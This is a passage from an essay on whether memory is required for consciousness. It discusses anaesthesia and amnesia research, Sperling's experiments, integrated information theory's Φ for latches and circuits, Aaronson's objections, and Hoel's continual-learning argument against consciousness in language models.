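If any of the three factors is zero, there will be no report, and the missing report doesn't reveal which factor was responsible.

Drugs can bring the second factor close to zero while a person is plainly awake. *Effect of flumazenil on recovery of memory following recovery of consciousness* describes a trial with 44 patients who had breast surgery under remimazolam, a short-acting sedative. After they woke, half received flumazenil, which blocks remimazolam. The researchers showed everyone a poster and asked them to remember it. An hour after waking, 21 of the 22 patients who got flumazenil remembered the poster, compared with 9 of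 the 22 who didn't. The other 13 patients in that second group didn't remember the poster, though they had looked at it and listened to the request.

Experiments on mice suggest that sedation and amnesia work through partly different mechanisms. Kordas reports that the anaesthetic etomidate normally impairs memory, but not in mice without a certain receptor that is common in the hippocampus. The drug sedated these mice as much as others.

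People often forget pain too. In *Incidence and predictors of postoperative recall of propofol injection pain*, patients often showed signs of pain when the anaesthetic went into the vein, but only about 10% remembered any pain the next day, and the signs didn't reliably predict who would. By contrast, people under ketamine may stop responding altogether and later describe vivid experiences, so a lack of response doesn't show that a person is unconscious either.

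The same caution applies to sleep. *Subjective experiences during dexmedetomidine- or propofol-induced unresponsiveness and non-rapid eye movement sleep* points out that waking with nothing to report shows only that a person has no memory of the preceding period.

It also applies to a well-known study of people crossing a courtyard. The Scientific American essay *How working memory could give rise to consciousness* reports that 75% of those on their mobile phones failed to spot a clown on a unicycle, and presents this as suggesting that there is no consciousness without attention. But the researchers asked people about the clown after they had walked past, so someone who saw it briefly and kept no memory of it would also have said no.

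Dennett denied that there is always a fact about whether someone had an experience and forgot it or never had it. But his argument concerned fractions of a second, whereas the forearm patients responded under anesthesia and researchers questioned them after surgery.

### Remembering without knowing it

Milner asked H.M. to trace the outline of a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror. This is hard at first because the hand seems to move the wrong way. H.M. got better over three days, although each day he had no memory of having done the task before and it didn't feel familiar. LeDoux, Michel and Lau (2020), in *A little history goes a long way*, describe how researchers later found that amnesic patients can also learn cognitive skills, form habits and acquire conditioned responses. In 1980 Larry Squire and Neal Cohen proposed that this kind of damage affects only declarative memory,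 which people can consciously recall.

Amnesic patients also show priming, in which encountering something once makes it easier to produce or recognise later. If they read "motel" in a list of words and are later asked to complete "mot–" with the first word that comes to mind, they write "motel" more often than would be expected by chance. They do much worse than other people when asked to recall the word from the list instead.

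*Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* objects that philosophers and psychologists have made too much of H.M.'s mirror drawing. He received spoken instructions every time and used that knowledge consciously while he drew. The paper is probably right that skill involves more conscious knowledge than the usual account allows. But the instructions were the same on the third day as on the first, so they don't explain why he improved. He retained something from one day to the next that he couldn't recall.

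So a person can have a memory that affects what they do without being conscious of it. This counts against the claim that all memories are conscious, but it doesn't refute the any-storage reading, which is about systems rather than individual memories. H.M. and the other patients who learned a skill or showed priming were all conscious. To refute the any-storage reading with human cases, we would need a person who stores something while wholly unconscious.

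Kordas cites a review of 61 studies of anaesthetised patients, with 3,906 patients in 119 groups. The studies looked for implicit memory, meaning later effects of material that people can't knowingly recall. Researchers typically play words during the operation and test for priming afterwards. The studies found an effect in 43 of the 119 groups. However, the forearm studies suggest that some anaesthetised patients are conscious for a while, and those may be the ones who picked up the words. The result therefore can't show that unconscious people form memories, or that these patients were conscious.

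Skill learning also matters to anyone who ties consciousness to learning, as Erik Hoel does, because H.M. lost one way of learning and kept several others. (Hoel has his own answer for dementia.)

### Working memory for things people say they didn't see

Skills and priming last for days or hours, and few people expect them to be conscious. Finding something unconscious in working memory would be more surprising.

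In 2011, David Soto and colleagues flashed a striped patch on a screen for 16.67 milliseconds, followed by a pattern that made it hard to see. After a delay, they showed a second, clearly visible patch. People had to say whether it was tilted to the left or to the right of the first, and rate how well they had seen the first. Even when they said they hadn't seen the first patch at all, they judged the tilt correctly more often than chance. Soto and colleagues concluded that working memory had held the first patch without any awareness of it. Trübutschek and colleagues later found much the same for the location of an unseen target.

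The main objection is that people may have been weakly aware of the patch. Suppose that each flash produces a signal of strength x in the brain, that any signal above a level a produces at least a faint experience, and that a cautious person says "I saw it" only when x is above some higher level c. Then whenever

a < x < c

the person has a faint experience and reports none. A few trials like these could lift the score above chance, even if people remembered nothing at all from the trials on which they were truly unaware.

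LeDoux and colleagues describe how researchers dealt with the same worry about blindsight, that it might just be weak vision. Blindsight patients are worse at detecting that something is there than their success at choosing between two alternatives would predict, which isn't true of people with merely weak vision. A comparable result for briefly flashed patches would make Soto's conclusion much safer.

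Another explanation doesn't require any awareness of the patch. A person might get a hunch about the tilt straight after the flash and then consciously remember the hunch. In that case only the seeing was unconscious, because the hunch that working memory held through the delay was conscious.

The *Scientific American* essay proposes a compromise in which information can be fully stored in working memory, not stored at all, or in a large grey area between the two. Its author places the patch in the 2011 experiment in that grey area. If that is right, the experiment isn't a clear case of unconscious information in working memory, because the patch was never fully stored there.

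The essay then notes that some philosophers think there is also a grey area between conscious and unconscious, but it doesn't claim to have shown this. If consciousness and working memory both come in degrees and vary together, participants were slightly conscious of the patch, which is roughly the weak-awareness objection. If only working memory comes in degrees, the patch may have been partly stored and wholly unconscious, and a weaker form of Soto's result would stand. Either way, the proposal doesn't support the degree reading of the memory criterion, because it concerns how firmly a person holds one piece of information, not how much a whole system can store.

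### Sperling's letters

Block proposes the opposite, that people experience more than working memory can hold. His evidence goes back to an experiment the psychologist George Sperling published in 1960. Sperling flashed twelve letters, in three rows of four, for a twentieth of a second. People who tried to report them all managed four or five, but they often insisted that they had seen more and that the letters had faded while they named the first few.

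Sperling therefore asked for only part of the display. Just after the letters had gone, he played a high, medium or low tone to indicate the top, middle or bottom row. People could then report about three of the four letters in that row. They hadn't known in advance which row he would ask for, so they must have had about three letters available from each row, or

3 × 3 = 9

of the twelve. When he delayed the tone, the advantage shrank, and after about a second it had gone. There is, then, a visual store that holds more than working memory does but loses its contents very quickly.

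Block argues that this store reflects what people experience. They say they saw all the letters, and the tone experiment shows that detailed information about nearly all of them remained. The simplest explanation is that they experienced the whole display in detail but could move only about four letters into working memory before the rest faded.

His opponents agree that the information was in the brain but deny that all of it was conscious. They compare the impression of having seen everything to the belief that the light in a fridge is always on. The light is on whenever you open the door to check, but only because you opened it. Similarly, a person who wonders whether they can see the bottom row attends to it, and attention makes it conscious. On this view, someone who looks out over a valley full of cows and birdsong is conscious of only a few parts of it at any moment.

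Two later experiments favour the opponents, though not decisively. In 2009 Vincent de Gardelle and colleagues repeated Sperling's task but put some false letters in the rows that people didn't have to report. People still felt they had seen only real letters, so at least some of the detail they thought they had seen wasn't there. In 2013 Claire Sergent and colleagues showed people a faint patch and drew their attention to its location up to 400 milliseconds after it had disappeared, which made them more likely to say they had seen it. Sperling's tone might likewise have made a row of letters conscious after it had disappeared.

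Block can answer both objections. People may experience a shape in detail and still fail to classify it as a false letter, and a late cue may only help them keep an experience they would otherwise have lost. This is the same disagreement as the one between Orwellian and Stalinesque explanations. To find out whether someone experienced the bottom row, a researcher has to ask, and the answer depends on working memory.

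Block and his opponents agree that experience does not require long-term memory. Block ties experience to a memory store that lasts less than a second, and his opponents tie it to one that lasts a few seconds.

### How brief could the necessary memory be?

Everyone in these studies could retain information briefly. H.M. could repeat digits, and K.C.'s working memory was normal. The forearm patients heard requests such as "squeeze my hand twice if you are experiencing pain", which takes two or three seconds to say, and they had to remember the beginning until they heard the end. So the studies are consistent with the view that consciousness requires retaining information for a few seconds, or a fraction of a second.

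That view has some merit. A person who hears a melody seems to hear each note as following the last, and the philosopher Edmund Husserl thought that every moment of experience takes in what has just passed and what is about to come. It is hard to see how anyone could experience a melody, a spoken word or a moving dot without retaining some of what came before. But this argument covers only experiences of change, so it doesn't show that retention is necessary for experiencing an unchanging blue, or the pain lasting a hundredth of a second that Richet discussed.

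Nobody has found a conscious person without brief retention, but such a person couldn't follow a question or finish an answer, so researchers couldn't recognise the case if they met one. The lack of counterexamples is therefore only weak evidence that brief retention is necessary. Even if it is necessary, it doesn't help to tell which systems are conscious, since a light switch can hold its state for years.

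Long-term memory capacity is a much worse criterion. A patient who is anaesthetised at nine and wakes at noon still knows her name and how to ride a bicycle, so her brain must have kept those memories all morning. Her memory capacity is the same at ten as at noon, so the degree reading implies that she is equally conscious at both times, whether or not she is experiencing anything at ten. Some patients may be conscious for part of an operation, but few people believe that every patient is conscious throughout. According to Kordas, the clearest change under anaesthesia is in how well activity in different layers and distant regions of the cortex stays coordinated.

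## Does the way the memory is connected make the difference?

Anaesthesia changes how parts of the brain work together rather than how much they can store, so perhaps consciousness depends on how the parts of a memory are connected. Integrated information theory is the most exact version of this idea. It defines a measure, Φ (phi), of how far a system acts as a whole, and for a latch Φ is simple enough to calculate by hand.

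The theory has changed a good deal since Giulio Tononi published it in 2004. Version 3.0 followed in 2014, and the current version, 4.0, in 2023. The 2004 formula is the easiest to follow, but the later changes matter for switches.

### The photodiode and the camera

In *An information integration theory of consciousness* (2004), Giulio Tononi asks you to imagine watching a blank screen that turns on and off, and saying "light" when it is on and "dark" when it is off. A photodiode, a simple light sensor, sits next to you and beeps when the screen lights up. You both tell light from dark, but presumably only you see anything.

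Tononi begins with the number of alternatives. The photodiode has two states, so it generates log₂ 2 = 1 bit when it enters one of them. The screen could have shown you any frame of any film instead, and each frame would have put you in a different state. When you see plain light, you rule out all those alternatives, whether or not you think about them.

So far this is much like the capacity criterion, but Tononi then explains why it isn't enough. The sensor chip of an idealised one-megapixel camera is a collection of a million photodiodes. If each has two states, the chip has 2^1,000,000 joint states, or a capacity of a million bits. It too would enter a different state for every frame of every film, yet Tononi thinks nobody would believe the camera is conscious.

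The camera's sensors don't interact with each other. If someone cut the chip into a million separate photodiodes, each would respond to light exactly as before. Cutting the connections in your brain, by contrast, would be disastrous. Surgeons sometimes cut the connection between its two halves, and according to Tononi, even this single cut leaves two separate conscious subjects.

The camera's sensors respond to present light and needn't store anything, but the same point applies to memory if they are replaced with a million separate latches. This example is better than the earlier one of a warehouse full of switches because it shows the problem with counting bits, which is that a count of joint states treats a million independent things as one.

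### How to calculate Φ

Tononi's 2004 formula measures how much the parts of a system can affect one another:

1. Divide the system into two parts, A and B.
2. Set A's outputs at random, with every possibility equally likely, and measure how many bits of difference this makes to B. If A's output decides which of two equally likely states B enters, the answer is 1 bit. If B does the same thing whatever A does, it is 0. Tononi calls this the effective information from A to B, or EI(A→B).
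3. Do the same in the other direction to get EI(B→A), and add the two.
4. Repeat this for every way of dividing the system in two, and find the weakest link, the division across which the parts affect each other least. Φ is the total for that division.

A single element can't carry much information, so the split between it and the rest of a large system would nearly always look like the weakest link. Tononi therefore divides the total for each split by the capacity of its smaller part before comparing the splits. Φ is the original, undivided total for the split with the lowest result.

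For the camera, every division gives 0 + 0, so Φ = 0.

Because step 2 tries every possible output, Φ depends on what the parts could do to each other, even if they never do it. The search for the weakest link also gets long quickly, because n elements can be divided in two in 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 ways, which is 511 for ten elements and over 500 trillion for fifty.

In the 2004 version, a group of elements is conscious if its Φ is above zero and it isn't part of a larger group with a higher Φ. Later versions allow only one of any set of overlapping groups to be conscious. These rules help with the problem of too many subjects. If the ten switches on a panel are latches that don't affect one another, any group of two or more has Φ = 0, so the panel contains at most ten conscious systems instead of 1,023.

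### The latch and the delay chain

There is only one way to divide a latch, between its two inverters. If the first inverter's output is random, the second always gives the opposite, which is 1 bit of difference. The same is true in reverse, so by the 2004 formula

Φ = 1 + 1 = 2 bits

A latch that stores one bit therefore has a higher Φ than a camera chip with a capacity of a million. (Φ can be larger than the latch's capacity because the formula tries out each inverter's values separately, while in a working latch the two always settle on opposite values.)

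An element without feedback that passes on its input one step later also stores one bit, but it has no Φ in the 2004 version because it can't be divided into parts. If its output goes to a second element of the same kind, the pair stores the last two inputs. The first element makes 1 bit of difference to the second, and the second makes none to the first. The 2004 formula therefore gives this chain Φ = 1 + 0 = 1 bit, even without feedback.

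Version 3.0 removed that result. Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi (2014), in *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, cut the connections in one direction at a time and keep the smaller value, which for the chain is 0. They compare the second element to an employee who transcribes recordings of board meetings but has no way to reply, and so isn't part of the board.

Under this rule, a chain can store as many past inputs as you like and still have Φ = 0. Oizumi and colleagues give an example in which a network with feedback has a Φ of 0.76. They then describe a larger network with no feedback that responds to inputs in the same way for at least four time steps, because it passes its past states down a chain. On their theory the first network is conscious and the second isn't, although both make the same use of the past. (Critics have built an objection called the unfolding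 argument on this kind of equivalence.)

### A conscious photodiode with a memory

Tononi's original photodiode has no feedback, so it is unconscious under version 3.0. But Oizumi and colleagues describe a "minimally conscious" photodiode, which is the closest published case to the light switch.

It has two elements, a detector D and a predictor P. D receives two light inputs from outside and one input from P, and turns on if at least two of the three are on. P copies D one step later. Oizumi and colleagues say that P "serves as a 'memory'" of D's last state. P also acts as a prediction, because when P is on, D needs only one light input to turn on instead of two.

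| Light inputs on | D at the next step | Effect on the pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | off, whatever P is | both end up off |
| 1 | the same as P is now | they stay on or stay off |
| 2 | on, whatever P is | both end up on |

This device is a latch. Two lights set it to "on", no lights reset it to "off", and with one light it keeps whichever state it was in.

Oizumi and colleagues calculate that D and P together have Φ = 1 when one light input is on. Each element's state carries information about the other's past and future, and any cut destroys some of that information. They conclude that the device is minimally conscious.

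Version 3.0 also gives the latch in a push-button a Φ of 1. Let a be the first inverter's output and b the opposite of the second inverter's output. At each step, a takes the value b had and b takes the value a had, as D and P do when one light is on. Swapping the labels "on" and "off" in one element doesn't change how the two affect each other, so Φ stays the same.

Version 3.0 calculates Φ with everything outside the system held fixed. If both lights are on, D turns on whatever P does, and if neither is on, D turns off whatever P does. In both cases P makes no difference to D, so Φ falls to 0. Version 3.0 therefore has the odd consequence that the photodiode is conscious while it holds a record but not while the light is writing one.

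This conflicts with Chalmers's intuition that experience requires some sort of activity, and with Brette's argument that nothing in a fixed state can experience anything. Oizumi and colleagues openly accept the conflict. They also count a ring of four elements that are all off as conscious, because each element could still affect the next.

Oizumi and colleagues describe the photodiode's experience as roughly "it is like this rather than not like this". On their account the experience has nothing to do with light, so a heat detector with the same wiring would have the same experience, as would two identical photodiodes facing different scenes. Brette had complained that only an outside observer can link a thermostat's state to temperature. Oizumi and colleagues accept this, but they think an experience consists entirely of how a system's elements constrain one another, so the device doesn't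 need to represent anything outside itself. This makes it a little easier to accept that a latch is conscious, since it would experience only one bare contrast. It also makes the claim harder to test, because the experience has no connection to anything the device detects.

### Same memory, different Φ

*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2023) contains an even cleaner comparison. It describes three circuits that could each control a tollbooth whose gate opens after eight coins. The circuit has to store how many coins the tollbooth has received, from zero to seven, which takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Each of the three circuits has three two-state elements, cycles through eight internal states, and opens the gate on the eighth coin.

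Version 4.0 uses two measures. The first, φₛ, is used to determine whether a set of elements forms a single system. The second, Φ, measures how much consciousness there is by adding up all the irreducible causes and effects within that system. Both are in "ibits", which are bits weighted by a probability.

| Circuit | Capacity | φₛ | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First counter | 3 bits | 2 | 21.01 |
| Second counter | 3 bits | 2 | 3.64 |
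| Third counter | 3 bits | 0 | none as a whole |

In the third counter, one element affects the other two, but they don't affect it. Under the theory, the counter is therefore three tiny conscious systems rather than a single one.

The gap can be much wider. The paper also compares two networks of six elements, both with the same 64 joint states. In one, each element copies its neighbour around a ring, and Φ is 7.65. In the other, the elements have richer and more varied connections, and Φ is 11,452.

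A latch is an integrated system in version 4.0 too. Its present state fixes its next state with certainty. If noise replaced the signals in both directions, the latch would reach that state only a quarter of the time, so

φₛ = 1 × log₂(1 ÷ ¼) = 2 ibits

That equals the φₛ of the first two coin counters. The latch's Φ is still small, because two elements can have only a few causes and effects between them.

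### Aaronson's conscious grid

In *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)* (2014), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected that integrated information theory implies some simple devices are far more conscious than people. He thought it "would be fine" if the theory implied only that simple devices such as photodiodes were slightly conscious.

Aaronson's first example is a machine that stores n numbers, each from 0 to p − 1, where p is a large prime. At every step it replaces each number with a weighted sum of all n numbers, keeping only the remainder after division by p. He chose the weights so that every group of new numbers depends as strongly as possible on every group of old ones. Each part then affects the other as much as the smaller part's capacity allows, however you split the machine in two.

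This caused a problem for the formula, because every division tied for weakest link and Φ had no definite value. Aaronson broke the tie by making the new numbers come in identical pairs. That change reduced the integration, but it gave Φ a definite and very large value:

Φ = (n/2) log₂ p

The machine's total capacity is n log₂ p, so its Φ is half of that. With n around 10¹⁴, which Aaronson thought existing computers could handle, Φ would exceed any plausible value for a human brain. Yet the machine only computes the values of a polynomial, much like the error-correcting codes on CDs and DVDs.

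Aaronson argued that connecting each gate to only a few others, as in a real circuit, need not bring Φ back down, because another kind of error-correcting code has the same effect with so few connections. Its gates only need to check whether an odd number of their inputs are 1. For two inputs, this is the ⊕ rule that flips the push-button.

Tononi sent Aaronson a 14-page reply, which Aaronson published and answered in *Giulio Tononi and Me*. Tononi accepted that a large network of such gates would be conscious, and added that a flat square grid of them would be conscious too. Aaronson put the grid's Φ at about √n for n gates, while a single line of gates has a small Φ however long it is. The weakest-link rule explains the difference, because cutting a square grid in half means cutting about √n connections, while cutting a line means cutting only one. The theory is therefore largely consistent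 with Herzog and colleagues' view that a very long line is no better a candidate for consciousness than a few neurons. But ten billion gates rearranged into a square would have a Φ of around 100,000.

Tononi's main defence was that common sense is a poor guide. People once found it obvious that the Sun goes round the Earth, so a theory of consciousness should be judged by facts about the brain instead. For example, the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, has 69 billion neurons compared with the cortex's 16 billion, yet surgeons can remove it with hardly any effect on a person's consciousness. The cerebellum's modules have few connections with one another, so the theory predicts that it integrates little information.

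Aaronson replied that we need some clear cases before we can know what a theory is about. If a new thermometer showed that boiling water is colder than ice, we would conclude that it measured something other than heat, not that science had overturned common sense. He thought that a theory that implies a grid of gates is conscious likewise describes something other than consciousness.

He also asked how Tononi knew that the cerebellum was unconscious. It might have a separate consciousness of its own, and dreamless sleep might be full of experiences that nobody remembers. Tononi dismisses these possibilities as implausible, but he doesn't let his critics dismiss the idea of a conscious grid for the same reason. I think Aaronson is right. Tononi had himself introduced the need for integration by pointing out that nobody would believe a camera is conscious, and if that judgement is good evidence,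 it is hard to see why a similar judgement about the grid is worthless.

Tononi can reply that the theory rests on features that every experience is supposed to have, not on the camera. For example, someone who reads "SONO" on a page has one experience of the whole word, not separate experiences of "SO" and "NO". Tononi then asks what a physical system must be like to have experiences with those features. Aaronson doubted that such general principles could lead to one particular formula, especially since the formula kept changing.

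Finally, Tononi appealed to the experience of looking at a blank wall. You are aware of many locations and how they relate to one another, and he argued that something with the causal structure of a grid must be producing that experience. Aaronson replied that a rope also looks richly structured, with every point to the left or right of every other, yet Tononi's theory implies that a line of gates isn't conscious. A more basic problem is that the experience of a wall belongs to the person looking at it. Even if the brain uses a grid to produce that experience, a grid by itself wouldn't necessarily have it.

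Aaronson's argument does not rule out a weaker theory. He allowed that a high Φ might be one of many necessary conditions for consciousness, and a reasonable clue to which parts of the brain matter for it.

### What brain experiments support

Michael Cerullo attacked the theory's foundations in *The Problem with Phi* (2015). Tononi assumes that an experience is informative because of the alternatives it rules out. Seeing a plain white screen, for example, rules out every film frame. Cerullo found no justification for this principle. He also made up a deliberately trivial theory of consciousness and argued that it explained the evidence from neuroscience just as well. The evidence from the cerebellum likewise gives little support to Φ in particular, because many theories could predict that a part of the brain with few internal connections contributes little to consciousness.

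The best evidence that organisation matters comes from experiments in which researchers stimulate the brain with a magnetic pulse and record the electrical response. *Integrated information theory* (Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results. In people who are awake, the response spreads widely across the cortex and varies from place to place. In deep sleep or under anaesthesia, it stays near the site of the pulse and varies little. Doctors have used a score based on this difference to assess brain-injured patients who can't respond.

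So the score tracks something that memory capacity misses, but it isn't Φ. Barrett and colleagues stress that researchers have computed only stand-ins for the theory's quantities, and that these stand-ins don't even approximate them. They add that the results also fit other theories, arguably including global workspace theory. They therefore distinguish a "weak" version of the theory, used to find measures that correlate with consciousness in particular experiments, from a "strong" version, in which consciousness is identical to the theory's quantities everywhere. The pulse experiments support the weak version, which has no implications for light switches.

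The strong version remains controversial. In 2025 a group of critics writing as "IIT-Concerned" disputed that the theory was scientific, and Tononi and colleagues replied. Barrett and colleagues are more sympathetic. They accept that the theory implies space is filled with tiny conscious or "proto-conscious" systems, but don't consider this a problem.

### Does the light switch count as conscious?

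The strong theory doesn't count the camera, the warehouse of switches or the chain that stores information without feedback as conscious, but it does count the latch. A critic who is certain that a push-button isn't conscious can therefore use that example against integrated information theory just as well as against the any-storage reading. A defender's main reply is the one Tononi gave about the grid.

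For Φ to be above zero, a system's present state must depend on its own past and affect its own future. Such a system stores a state for at least one time step, so the theory implies a version of the necessity reading. The system also needs feedback, and without it a larger memory doesn't raise Φ above zero.

The ordinary rocker switch is a harder case than the latch. Version 3.0 excludes single elements because they can't be divided, so a rocker that counts as one element isn't conscious. Version 4.0 allows single elements to be conscious, and a rocker may well qualify because its next position depends on its current one.

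But a real rocker can be treated as a single element, as a lever, a spring and some metal contacts, or as an enormous number of atoms. Barrett and colleagues explain that the result depends on how someone divides an object into parts, how long a time step is, and what counts as a state of each part. The theory's rule is to choose the description that gives the highest values, which would mean comparing every possible description of the switch. Nobody has done this for any physical object, and Barrett and colleagues argue that Φ isn't well defined for one. The values for the latch therefore apply only to a circuit diagram, and nobody knows what Φ would be for the switch on the wall.

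## Is continual learning a better criterion than storage?

A light switch keeps a record of its last position, but few people would say it had learned anything. Perhaps a conscious system has to keep changing in response to what happens to it. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel argues for a similar view in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2026). He thinks most theories of consciousness fail as science, but those based on continual learning may not. He also concludes that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are not conscious, because they have stopped learning by the time anyone uses them.

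### Predictions and inferences

Hoel begins with what it takes to test a theory of consciousness. Let O be the set of possible observations of a system and E the set of possible experiences. A test compares two functions:

pred: O → E

inf: O → E

The prediction comes from applying the theory to the data it requires, such as a brain scan or a value of Φ. The inference is based on what the system says and does, such as pressing a button for red, and shouldn't depend on any particular theory. If the two keep disagreeing, the theory is false.

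Adrien Doerig and colleagues deliberately construct such disagreements in the unfolding argument, which they directed at integrated information theory. For any recurrent network (one with feedback), there is a feedforward network (one without it) that gives the same outputs for the same inputs, or comes as close as you like. The recurrent network may have a high Φ, while the feedforward one has a Φ of zero. A researcher who relies on behaviour will infer the same experience in both, so the theory must be wrong about at least one of them.

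Hoel, who took his doctorate under Tononi, had worked with Johannes Kleiner to generalise this argument into a dilemma. A theory that bases its predictions on a system's inner workings is refuted if its prediction changes when we swap the system for one with different workings but the same behaviour. A theorist can avoid this by basing the predictions on behaviour instead. But if being conscious just means behaving as if conscious, the predictions can't differ from the behavioural evidence, so no observation could count against the theory. Hoel calls such theories trivial.

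The blogger Julian D'Costa illustrates this in *Any Realizable Implementation of a Sufficiently Large Lookup Table Must Be Conscious* with two chips that multiply single digits. One stores the answers in 100 memory cells, so the cell for 7 and 8 contains 56. The other calculates each answer in several steps, by shifting and adding. If a theory ties consciousness to the flow of information inside a system, it has to treat the chips differently, even though they give the same answers. A theory based on getting the right product would treat them alike, but it would only restate what the answers already show.

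### From a lookup table to a language model

The 100-cell chip is a lookup table, a device that lists an output for every input and simply finds the right entry. Hoel argues that a lookup table has almost no internal activity, so a theory could classify it as conscious only on the basis of the outputs it lists. But those outputs are also the behavioural evidence, so the theory would be trivial. He assumes that trivial theories are false and concludes that lookup tables aren't conscious.

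He then builds a chain from a lookup table L, through a simple network N, to a language model M:

L ↔ N ↔ M

M has fixed weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections between its artificial neurons. N is a feedforward network with a single layer between input and output. If that layer is wide enough, N can imitate M as closely as you like, and L can list everything N does.

Suppose a theory implies that M is conscious because it has many layers. Replacing M with the table L changes the theory's conclusion but not the behaviour, so the theory is refuted. If the theory instead doesn't rely on any property that M has and L lacks, it implies that L is conscious too, which makes it trivial. Hoel concludes that no acceptable theory could count M as conscious, and therefore that M isn't conscious.

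He makes a similar argument against theories that identify consciousness with a certain kind of computation. For any program, there is a shortest program that calculates the same function. A theory must either allow that these two programs can differ in consciousness despite behaving the same way, or imply that the details of the original program don't matter.

Hoel argues that this reasoning can work for language models without showing that people are unconscious too. He says that people differ from a lookup table in many more ways than language models do, which gives theories of consciousness more differences to draw on, and that it isn't clear whether a person's behaviour could be written out as a table. The difference he relies on most is that people keep learning.

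### Does the disproof work?

The table for even a small language model would be absurdly large. D'Costa did the calculation for Pythia-12b, which takes in up to 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,688. The number of full-length inputs is

50,688²⁰⁴⁸ ≈ 4 × 10⁹⁶³⁵

and D'Costa puts the size of the table at 1.8 × 10⁹⁶⁴¹ bytes, while the model itself takes up about 40 gigabytes. Nobody could ever build this table and watch what it does. D'Costa therefore argues that there is no behavioural inference about it to compare with a theory's prediction. Moreover, anyone who meets this kind of behaviour in real life can be sure that something more interesting than a table is producing it.

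Hoel replied that his argument never required anyone to build the table. If physicists could describe a machine that would refute general relativity, they wouldn't be reassured that it was too big to build. He added that the table is only the simplest of several substitutes. His first point seems right, since a theory of consciousness ought to give sensible answers about imaginary systems too. But Hoel also mentions, as one reason to treat people differently, that substitutes for language models are "constructible" by known methods. If it doesn't matter that nobody could build the table, that reason is much weaker.

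Other critics question the assumption that trivial theories are false. In *Did Erik Hoel just disprove LLM consciousness?*, the blogger jacktlab objects that this assumption excludes two established views without argument. Illusionists hold that there is nothing further to explain once we have explained why people report experiences and how those experiences affect them. Interactionist dualists hold that a non-physical mind affects the brain in ways scientists could in principle measure.

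Hoel regards both views as extreme and thinks that neither would support the case that language models are conscious. If consciousness is an illusion, language models don't have it. If minds act on matter, a mind in a computer would have to change bits without breaking the program. jacktlab answered that illusionists accept that pleasure and pain exist and deny only that they have private, indescribable qualities. People would still matter morally if they lacked such qualities, so showing that a language model lacks them wouldn't settle whether it matters morally.

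A follow-up post by the same blogger, jackmastermind's *Why "A Disproof of LLM Consciousness" fails*, compares the argument to a dispute among medieval scientists about water. They agree to call something water if it looks like water. When someone produces pure ethanol, which looks the same, the scientists announce that water can't be H₂O. (The post wrongly says that ethanol contains no hydrogen, but the example still works because ethanol isn't H₂O.) Their mistake was to rely on such a poor test.

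The same could be true of consciousness. A person's words are good evidence of what they feel, partly because we know roughly what kind of creature is speaking. If we discovered a speaker was a lookup table, we would probably stop treating its words as evidence of feeling. Hoel's argument works only if the inference stays the same after the swap, but it's more reasonable to let it change.

Hoel acknowledges his assumption and says his conclusion can be restated without it by replacing "a non-conscious system" with "a system for which there are no non-trivial theories of consciousness available". The argument would then show that science could never establish that a language model with fixed weights was conscious. That would be an important result, but the model might still be conscious.

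### Why learning is supposed to escape

The chain from L to M works only if a system has a fixed list of inputs and outputs. A learner doesn't have one, because its response to an input can depend on what it has met before. Hoel writes f for a system's input–output function and Δf for the change that learning makes to it. He calls a system static (Δf = 0) if the same input can never yield different outputs at different times, ignoring differences that arise from randomness or from internal changes that the inputs didn't cause. A chatbot that picks its words partly at random can therefore be static even if its answers to the same prompt always differ.

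A static table can't stand in for a learner in an experiment that tests for learning, because its answers don't change with experience, so swapping one in doesn't refute a theory based on learning. Hoel argues that such a theory isn't trivial either, because a system can learn something without showing it, which psychologists call latent learning. Two systems may temporarily behave alike although only one has changed inside, and the theory will then make different predictions about them.

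The continual learning criterion makes different predictions about systems with the same behaviour, which is a little awkward because such predictions also refuted the other theories. Hoel can reply that those theories went wrong everywhere at once, whereas a latent difference between two systems may well show up in their later behaviour.

A more serious difficulty is that a substitute for a learner needn't be static. A box could record every input it receives and look up the entire record in a table. For a push-button, the table would list "on" for every record with an odd number of presses. With a large enough table, the box could copy any learner whose responses depend only on its starting state and its past inputs. A reader of jacktlab's post argued similarly that if everything a human brain takes in over a minute is treated as one long input, a table could in principle list the brain's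 output for every possible minute.

Hoel answers that a table like this takes the history as an extra input, so it doesn't do the same job as the learner. If the substitute changes its own memory, he counts it as a learner too. But a theory based on learning must still classify the recording box as conscious or not. If the box counts as conscious, then a lookup table attached to a tape recorder is conscious. If it doesn't, the theory classifies two systems with the same behaviour differently, which refutes it by Hoel's own standard.

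Hoel acknowledges that he has ruled out only static substitutes. Theories based on learning therefore avoid one objection that applies to many other theories, but nobody has shown that they avoid the whole dilemma.

He also argues that the learning must continue for as long as the experience does. If it paused while the theory still counted the system as conscious, someone could swap in a static system during the pause. He suggests that perhaps "every experience must leave a trace for it to be an experience at all", which is close to what Richet wrote in 1884 about very brief pains.

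### The two switches again

Hoel doesn't discuss light switches, but his definition of a static system is easy to apply to them.

Pressing a latching push-button twice in the same way turns a lamp on and then off. The second press has a different result because of the first, so the button is not static.

Whether the rocker is static depends on what counts as an input. It is static if only presses count, because a given press always has the same result. If "no touch" also counts, the rocker isn't static, because the lamp can be on or off when no one touches the switch, depending on the last press.

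| System | Input given at two times | Output | Static? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-button with a latch | One press | On, then off | No |
| Rocker, presses only | Press the top | On both times | Yes |
| Rocker, "no touch" included | No touch | Depends on the last press | No |
| Memory stick | Read the same address | Depends on what was last written there | No |
| Language model with fixed weights | The same complete text | The same probabilities | Yes |

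Block's Coke machine isn't static either, since the first nickel produces nothing and the second produces a Coke. In general, a system isn't static if an input can change it in a way that affects later outputs, which is nearly the definition of having a stored state. Taken literally, then, Hoel's definition requires little more than storage.

Hoel offers continual learning only as a necessary condition for consciousness, so this doesn't refute him. But it shows that the condition excludes little, since a Coke machine meets it even though a language model that can explain quantum mechanics does not.

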